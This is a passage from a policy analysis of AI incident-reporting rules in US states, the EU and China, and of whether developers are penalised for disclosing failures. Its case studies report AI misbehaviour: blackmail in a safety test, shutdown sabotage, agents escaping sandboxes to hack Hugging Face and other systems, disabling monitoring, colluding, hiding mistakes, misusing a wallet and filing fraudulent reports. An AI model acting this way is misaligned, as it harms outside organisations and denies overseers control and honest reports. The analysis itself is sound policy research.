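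If the warning is right, exempting small developers can make their disclosures look worse. A large company that files a report can tell its investors and customers that the law required it to, but a lab below the computing threshold always reports voluntarily, so people may wonder what was so bad that it chose to report it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall under the European rules but not the American ones.

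Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not require a minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

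The deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice. *Beyond Predictable Paths* calls the code's ninth commitment, on serious incidents, the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. A developer that signs the code promises an initial report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten days for deaths, and fifteen days for other serious harm. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that its reporting is adequate.

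The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then get two more years to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of these models in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A separate duty to report serious incidents covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The reporting duty nominally applies from 2 August 2026, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes. But the rules for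 deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

The table compares the three state laws with the European rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
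| Who must report | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Same | Same | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
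| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Same | Same | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
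| Who risks the fine | Frontier developers with revenues over $500 million | Same | Same | Any developer with the duty |

In the three states, the 24-hour warning goes to a suitable authority, such as the police, which may not be the recipient listed in the table.

### European relief and its limits

The AI Act lets small and medium-sized companies use simplified documentation for high-risk systems. It also caps many of their fines at a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower, while larger companies face whichever is higher. With a limit of 3% or €15 million, a company with a turnover of €10 million would risk a fine of up to €300,000 instead of €15 million. The Omnibus extended several of these measures to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. Small companies, start-ups and small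 mid-caps will also get priority access to a planned EU "sandbox", where developers test systems under a regulator's supervision.

The article on fines for general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, has no lower cap for small companies. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. That is 30% of turnover for a company with €50 million and three times the turnover of a company with €5 million. The Commission must set a proportionate fine, so it is unlikely to demand close to the maximum from a tiny lab, but a frightened founder may look only at the maximum.

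The American laws do the opposite, with a threshold at almost the same company size. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue can't be fined for failing to report. Just above that threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue.

Open-weight developers get some relief in Europe too. If a model has a free and open-source licence, its developer need not prepare the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and for companies building on the model. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. Only developers of those models must report incidents, so the reporting rules are the same for open-weight and closed developers.

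Compliance has fixed costs, which take a larger share of revenue at small companies. Suppose a developer needs two specialists who together cost $500,000 a year. That is 5% of revenue for a lab earning $10 million and 0.005% for a company earning $10 billion. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by ACT, an association that lobbies for small technology firms, reports members' concerns that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for them. ACT thinks the Omnibus addresses several of these concerns but leaves gaps.

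A developer covered by all four laws will have to meet different deadlines and report to several authorities, which adds to the cost of compliance. Bommasani and colleagues consider harmonising the rules critical to reducing this burden. The three state laws share their definitions and let a developer comply through an equivalent federal rule if the state has approved one. Proposals to simplify the EU's rules on cybersecurity incidents and data breaches were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

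### China

China's main rules on reporting incidents come from cybersecurity law and don't depend on the size of a company or its models. National measures in force since November 2025 apply to "network operators", a term that includes almost any company offering an online service in China, even a ten-person company running a chatbot.

In China, whether an operator must report an incident depends on its severity. Operators must report incidents that are at least "relatively major", such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Ordinary operators have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their supervising authority and the police.

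These measures concern damage to networks, data and online services. They would cover a large leak from a chatbot's servers, but probably not a test in which a model behaved deceptively without causing harm. A Chinese lab could therefore have a much tighter deadline than an American one for reporting an ordinary security breach, yet have no duty under these rules to report the kind of failure that most worries AI safety researchers.

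Under the measures, an operator that had reasonable protections in place, followed its emergency plan, reduced the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. If a late, false or missing report leads to serious harm, the operator and the people responsible face heavier penalties. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for security failures with especially serious consequences.

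On paper, China reduces the disclosure penalty (D) for prompt reports and raises the concealment penalty (H). The American laws offer no comparable reduction. But China's leniency is discretionary, and a small operator that couldn't afford reasonable protections before the incident may not qualify.

The American and European laws apply to foreign developers too. The state laws have no exemption based on nationality, and New York expressly covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. This requirement adds a cost for Chinese and American developers alike.

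### How exemptions affect the incentive to disclose

These laws give little support to the claim that small developers suffer a larger penalty for disclosing. The fines in the table punish a failure to report, so they count toward H, not D. No law in the table fines a developer of any size for filing an honest report.

Filing a report still carries risk, because none of the three states gives a developer immunity in return. Illinois sends each report directly to its attorney general, who enforces the act, and New York's office must consider forwarding reports to that state's attorney general. Confidentiality keeps the report from journalists and rivals but not from a potential plaintiff. This risk is part of D for developers of every size, though a small lab may find a lawsuit harder to survive.

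D also excludes most compliance costs, because a developer pays for its audits and risk plans whether or not it ever discloses a failure. Only the extra cost of preparing and defending a particular report counts, and preparing a form as short as California's should be cheap.

Leniency towards small labs can therefore encourage them to hide failures. In the earlier example, the small lab with a D of 20 hid its failure because hiding had an expected cost of 18, a 30% chance of losing 60. Suppose the units are millions of dollars and the 60 includes no fine for failing to report. Extending California's $1 million fine to this lab would raise the expected cost of hiding to 18.3, so it would still hide. A fine of 15 million would raise it to 22.5, and the lab would disclose. Although the European maximum looks harsh for a small company, it could encourage disclosure more than the American exemption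 does, provided the lab can pay and believes the regulator would impose something close to the maximum.

Small labs may also file fewer reports because most of them don't have to. California's first annual summary of reports is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. All three will combine the reports and remove developers' names. The summaries won't show which kinds of developers aren't filing reports unless the states also break down the totals by developer size and by whether the model's weights were public.

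## What happened to the large US developers that disclosed failures?

The large US developers that disclosed failures in 2025 and 2026 faced hostile headlines, investigations and lawsuits. Most of these penalties were for the failures themselves, for slow reporting or for earlier promises about safety. But openness also had a downside, because California and a group of nonprofits quoted the companies' own statements against them in court.

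### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page report on its safety tests. In one test, the model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a newer AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to expose the affair if the company shut it down.

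Goldman (2025) described the reaction in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, written for Fortune. Headlines said that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". People on social media also attacked Anthropic over another test, in which the model had alerted the authorities to what it considered unethical use. Some argued that the results would make users distrust both the model and the company.

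Of the episodes in the record, this one comes closest to a pure disclosure penalty (D). The blackmail was fictional, so no victim could complain or sue, and Anthropic ran the test before it released the model. If Anthropic had left the result out of its report, it would probably have avoided the headlines. But the only losses Goldman describes are headlines and angry posts, with no cancelled contracts, fines or investigations.

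Leaving the result out would have carried some risk, because outsiders can run similar tests once a model is public. The same week, Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. OpenAI could not control when that result came out or how Palisade described it.

Goldman worried that the backlash would make other companies less forthcoming. Two cases of limited disclosure came before the backlash, in March and April 2025, so they can't be a response to it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model's release, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager". In May OpenAI became more forthcoming and opened a web page explaining how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

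Anthropic hoped its openness would pressure rivals to be more open too. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led its platform products, called this a "race to the top". Goldman's article gives no evidence that this happened either. Rivals had several reasons to publish more or less in 2025, and one episode can't show which of them mattered.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Fourteen months later, in July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then moving through OpenAI's research computers until they found one connected to the internet. They used stolen credentials, among other things, to enter Hugging Face's systems.

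Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Boone (2026) in the Associated Press story *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI had little opportunity to hide the break-in. OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it days later. By then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to Reuters reporting cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The probability of discovery (p) was therefore close to 1, and silence would have gained OpenAI very little time.

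State governments reacted within two weeks. On 3 August Iowa's attorney general and 14 others demanded answers from OpenAI. The announcement, Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), complained of a complete lack of "oversight and transparency", even though OpenAI had promptly admitted the failure. Later that month Alabama, a member of the coalition, issued its own subpoena. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) gives inadequate oversight and safeguards as the reason.

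California also opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the state Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI also said in August that it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems, Insurance Journal reported. The slowdown may have been expensive for a company preparing to go public. But OpenAI would have needed the overhaul even if nobody outside had heard about the break-in, so most of the cost isn't part of D.

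### OpenAI's later disclosures

Outside researchers made the German wiki incident public in early September, and critics mainly faulted OpenAI for its silence. The company responded by promising a framework for disclosing such cases, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

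Under the framework, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case for review, and can appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers decide not to publish it. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, especially those involving other organisations, take longer. Legal and security obligations can also delay publication of the details. The scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can still decide to keep a case secret.

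The first six reports, published on 16 September, described the following behaviour:

- An unreleased model wrote notes telling its future self to disregard its developer's instructions. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
- Another model left itself instructions to hide mistakes, including "Be transparent only if asked".
- A model searched public code for exposed passwords and keys, failed to find the earnings figures it needed, and invented them.
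- Models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, in one case to create a web page they could cite as a source.
- Agents that should have been working separately exchanged answers through OpenAI's internal software store.
- Agents posted a workbook on public websites so other agents could read it, despite instructions to use only local files.

Outsiders would have struggled to discover several of these failures, because the notes and the messages in the software store never left OpenAI's computers. If OpenAI had considered only the chance of being caught, it would have had little reason to publish them. It may have expected the penalty for disclosure to be small, or wanted to rebuild trust after the wiki incident. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company also published its reports in the hope that they would inform shared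 standards and regulations. A company that supplies most of the examples may have more influence over the rules.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. The four published most recently all happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. In one of the four, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

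The wallet payment took place on 26 June. OpenAI discovered it at least two months later, in September, and reported it in mid-October, two to six weeks after discovering it. In this case, faster detection would have shortened the delay more than greater willingness to publish.

OpenAI disclosed at least one failure more quickly than it had disclosed earlier ones. On 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI disclosed this within ten days.

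### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other large developers admitted that their models had entered outside systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar case to CNN in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

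Anthropic's most embarrassing case had minor effects. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed this in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Earlier disclosure might therefore have avoided some of the criticism.

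California's suit over the break-ins names only OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta had also admitted to hacking by their models. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. But differences between the cases could justify treating OpenAI differently. Its attack lasted for days and involved hundreds of agents, the victim had to tell OpenAI what was happening, and OpenAI had more incidents on record.

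The comparison shows that penalties can vary among companies of similar size and nationality. If a small lab had received the same treatment as OpenAI while Anthropic, Google and Meta avoided it, people might have taken this as proof that courts are harsher on small labs.

### California's complaint

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers the public. The caption doesn't cite SB 53, the AI law under which OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in.

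Much of the complaint is about how OpenAI tested its models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed safeguards for its experiments, and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If a court accepts these allegations, OpenAI will pay for the failure and its carelessness, and it would owe the same amount if someone else had revealed the facts.

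Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public, because it had promised that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. He argues that OpenAI understood the danger, since it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company that had said nothing about its safeguards would be harder to accuse of deception, so the suit could discourage developers from making safety promises. Developers can avoid this risk, though, by keeping the promises they make.

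The state also drew on OpenAI's disclosures. Boone notes that Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI said its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Bonta also cites an OpenAI research report from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Huo says the suit mentions incidents from OpenAI's voluntary reports. After the break-in, OpenAI had also admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

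The October and November reports are the clearest examples of a disclosure penalty in the suit. Outsiders could not easily have learned that agents inside OpenAI had disabled its monitoring. By publishing this, OpenAI gave California evidence that the state might otherwise have obtained only through a subpoena or a whistleblower, or not at all.

The best-known figure in the complaint came from OpenAI's private admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Huo reports that this was more than OpenAI had published or outside researchers had found. Other developers could reasonably fear that whatever they tell a regulator may end up in a public lawsuit. However, OpenAI made the admission while the state was already investigating it, rather than coming forward beforehand.

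OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, less than a quarter of the 80, but the two figures measure different things. Some of the published cases, such as the invented earnings figures, may not be losses of control, and one published report can cover several episodes. The gap is consistent with OpenAI withholding serious incidents, but it could also reflect unfinished investigations or a different way of counting.

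California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI is withholding information, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state wants details of every incident the company knows about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, treats this alleged obstruction as one of the main accusations. Huo adds that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Pusateri replied that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

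OpenAI is therefore in trouble both for what it admitted and for what it allegedly left out. Admitting to more than 80 incidents without describing them may have been especially damaging, because the state then knew there was much more to find. A full account would have weakened the accusation of stonewalling but might have strengthened the accusation of unsafe testing. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have left OpenAI better or worse off.

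Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that California wants fines of $2,500 per violation. The total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, but $2.5 billion if a court counted a million misled users separately. California also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and the surrender of profits from the practices the state considers unlawful.

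### The private suit against five companies

Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The plaintiffs include the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group.

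Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face break-in and four other incidents. OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library and gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's models allegedly sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The complaint cites news stories for these four incidents.

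The plaintiffs then quote the companies' own warnings. They cite a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go very badly at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper considered harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs write that the defendants "have been frank about where this leaves us as a society", and ask the court to believe the defendants' warnings.

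In a 10 November amendment to the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. The plaintiffs quoted this against the company two days later. But Anthropic could not safely have left the warning out, because investors can sue a company that hides a material risk.

These statements are predictions, not reports of failures, so any loss they cause is not strictly part of D. But they may influence how lawyers advise a company. A developer could respond by talking less often about the end of the world while still reporting every failure. The public would then hear less about what the developer's leaders think, but would still learn as much about what its models had done.

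The list of defendants also suggests that staying silent would do little to protect a developer from a suit like this one. All four of the additional incidents in the opening list involve OpenAI or Anthropic, yet the plaintiffs also sued Google, Meta and SpaceX, and want the same order against each defendant. A company that had disclosed nothing would still be a target if it built powerful models and its chief executive had once called them dangerous. The plaintiffs probably chose the defendants more for their size and prominence than for their disclosures.

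### The FTC and Australia

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies. Axios, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), reported that Anthropic believed the investigation could be costly and force it to redesign its models.

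An investigation is expensive even if it ends without a fine. Anthropic's prompt disclosures evidently didn't prevent an FTC investigation, and may have prompted it. But the agency began investigating in the summer, when the Hugging Face break-in was already public, and it could have asked every large developer about similar incidents, whether or not they had disclosed any.

Australia objected partly to the delay. An OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. In some cases the agents reached employee records containing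 names, birth dates and addresses. Each warning discloses a failure to an organisation that may sue, though the organisation would probably be angrier if it later found the intrusion itself.

### What each penalty was for

The table sorts the cases by the main reason for the penalty. This takes some judgement, because critics often attacked the failure and the delay in the same sentence.

| Failure | Who revealed it | Time from event to disclosure | Consequence | Main reason for the penalty |
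|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test, 2025 | Anthropic | Published with the model | Hostile headlines and distrust | The disclosure |
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Days | State investigations and California's suit | The failure and misleading assurances |
| German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters | Leadership reportedly knew for weeks | Criticism and a promise to disclose more | The delay |
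| First six voluntary reports | OpenAI | Up to 11 months | Unflattering news coverage | The failures and the disclosure |
| Four cases from June | OpenAI | About four months | Unflattering news coverage | The failures and the delay |
| Agents disabling OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI | Unclear | Evidence in California's suit | The disclosure, which exposed a failure |
| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI told California, which published the figure | Varied | Evidence in California's suit | The failures and withheld details |
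| Australian health data portal | Public by September | About three months | Condemnation by the prime minister | The failure and possibly the delay |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | Unclear, since it searched old records | FTC scrutiny | The failures |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | About three months | Criticism from the police | The delay |

The blackmail test is the only case in the table where the developer was penalized almost entirely for the disclosure, and that penalty was also the mildest. The lawsuits and investigations were far more serious, but they mostly concern what the companies did or promises they allegedly broke. Someone who counted every lawsuit against a developer that disclosed a failure would therefore greatly overestimate D.

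The order of events also supports this. Fifteen states had challenged OpenAI and California had begun investigating it before OpenAI published its first voluntary reports on 16 September. Those reports can't have started the investigations, though they may have made California's eventual complaint longer and stronger. Estimating how much they added would require knowing whether California would have sued without them, and what it could have proved.

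Disclosure also gave OpenAI material for its defence. When California sued, Pusateri pointed to the company's technical reports, the independent reports it had published, and its new framework. If a judge or the public gives OpenAI credit for these, that credit will reduce D, and perhaps the penalty for the failure as well. So far, the state has given it little credit and has complained that the reports contain too little information.

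These cases weaken one assumption behind the claim about unequal penalties, that large developers are penalized lightly. OpenAI faces a state lawsuit, several investigations and a private suit that seeks to stop it from developing new models. It can probably afford better lawyers than a small lab, and it may survive penalties that would bankrupt one. But a small lab deciding whether to disclose a failure will see that even a rich company got into serious trouble. If the lab doesn't distinguish between being sued for a break-in and being sued for admitting one, it may become more secretive even if it has never seen a small lab punished.

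OpenAI kept disclosing failures after the investigations began. It published 19 cases in the first month of its framework, while California was investigating it and after several other states had demanded answers. The suit of 16 November gives it a stronger reason to withhold failures, because it now knows that its reports can appear in a complaint. If it publishes far fewer cases in the following months, it could be because it fears litigation, or because it has fewer failures to report now that it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing.

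## Do smaller labs and open-weight releasers pay more for the same failure?

There doesn't appear to be any controlled study of what small and large AI developers lose after the same failure. The evidence that small developers lose more consists of comparisons between individual pairs of companies, and the companies in each pair differ in more than size. For example, OpenAI is still in business despite its lawsuits and investigations, while a much smaller company that faced similar suits went bankrupt in October 2026.

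### Character.AI and OpenAI

Character.AI lets people chat with bots based on celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families then accused it of showing their children sexual content or encouraging them to harm themselves. The company, which had about 70 employees in 2025, settled five cases early in 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Kentucky also sued, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* lists the company's two founders as defendants too.

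Eight states and several private plaintiffs filed 13 similar complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and the advocacy group Tech Justice Law had already filed a dozen cases with other lawyers. One of the group's October suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

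OpenAI's size may have attracted some of these suits. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims resemble those they brought against Meta, which agreed to a landmark settlement in August. State lawyers who have just succeeded against one large company have good reason to sue another.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company's accounts suggest that the operational problems alone would have been enough to bankrupt it. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, according to figures relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That is about $9.5 million a month, while its revenue never exceeded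 $5.3 million a month. It would therefore have lost more than $4 million a month even if it had spent nothing on lawyers, offices or marketing.

Character.ai's legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but the company conceded in its court filings that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The company had also lost both founders, who went back to Google in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued.

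The lawsuits may have done more damage by frightening investors. Many AI companies lose money, but Koebler argues that Character.AI differs from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have repeatedly raised more, and from Google and Meta, which can subsidise AI with advertising. Lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from Character.AI, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). If so, similar accusations cut off funding for the smaller company but not for OpenAI. That would be an effect of size, though investors had other reasons to avoid a chatbot company that spent far more than it earned.

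Investors valued Character.ai at $1 billion in 2023. At auction, the winning bidder offered just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI, and Google joined the settlement. The companies didn't publish the terms, but if each had paid $20 million, that would have been about half an hour of revenue for Google and nearly four months of revenue for Character.AI, even at the rate of its best month. However, Google didn't run the chatbot, so the two companies weren't equally responsible.

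The families made the deaths public by going to court, and neither Character.AI nor OpenAI had disclosed them, so these cases can't be used to measure the disclosure penalty (D). At most, they suggest that a small company is less able to survive a given failure. A founder who has watched Character.AI collapse may conclude that admitting to a child's death would destroy a company, even though Character.AI admitted nothing voluntarily and was failing anyway.

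### Italy's fines on Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT. The following year it fined Luka, the small American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. In both cases it objected to the company's legal basis for using personal data and to its lack of age checks.

The Garante fined OpenAI three times as much as it fined Luka. OpenAI's revenue was nearly $4 billion in 2024, far more than three times Luka's, so Luka's fine was much larger as a share of revenue.

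The offences weren't identical, though. Part of OpenAI's fine was for failing to notify the Garante of a data breach. Without that part, the difference between the two shares would be even larger. OpenAI also said it would appeal, so the final fines may differ from those announced.

One reason for the imbalance is how European privacy law caps fines. For the most serious violations, the limit is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum can be a larger share of a small company's turnover, as it can under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. But the Garante did not punish either company for coming forward, so this pair also provides little evidence about D.

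### What open weights change

Outsiders who want to test a closed model depend on its developer, which can restrict their accounts or forbid some tests in its terms of use. They need no permission to test an open-weight model. In *BadLlama* (2023), for example, Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 for less than $200.

Publishing training data also helps outsiders find flaws. In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of images, included links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used part of the list to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open-weight image generator. Thiel could check the list because LAION, a German nonprofit, had published it. A company with a secret training set could have the same problem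 without outsiders knowing.

LAION withdrew the list within days, but withdrawing the model was harder. Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people kept sharing copies. Withdrawal was much easier for OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update for everyone within days.

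Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, outsiders also have longer to find its flaws. Suppose they have a 5% chance of finding a given flaw each month. If a developer retires its closed model after a year, the discovery probability (p) is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If people use an open-weight model for three years, p is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. In the earlier worked example, a developer with a D of 40 and an H (the concealment penalty) of 60 discloses once p passes two thirds. That developer would hide the flaw in the closed model but disclose it in the open-weight one.

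The same permanence can raise D. A closed-model developer can fix a flaw before describing it. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still have the flaw, and a detailed report may teach attackers how to exploit it. People harmed later can also cite the report as proof that the developer knew. An open-weight developer may therefore lose more by disclosing, even if courts and customers treat all developers alike. It may also stay silent to protect users, but then they won't know to switch to the corrected version.

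Easy outside testing also makes disclosure counts harder to interpret. If outsiders find most flaws in open-weight models first, the developers will have few left to disclose and may look secretive when they were only slow. A fairer measure would be the share of flaws the developer knew about before outsiders did, but that would require access to the developer's internal records.

### Do safety ratings punish failure or silence?

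Poor ratings are another possible penalty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. A panel of seven experts gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, a French company that releases open weights. The table shows the overall scores, out of 4.3, and the grades in three of the six areas.

| Company | Answered the survey | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Overall |
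|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D- | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | F | C- | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | C- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | No | D- | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

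Companies lose marks in the index both for failures and for not disclosing information. The "current harms" area comes closest to measuring failure, since it covers safety benchmarks, privacy and how companies respond to serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that have released open weights, score higher than Meta in this area. They score lower than Meta overall because they do worse in areas such as risk assessment and governance, where companies earn marks by running tests and publishing policies. DeepSeek's only grades above F are for current harms and information sharing.

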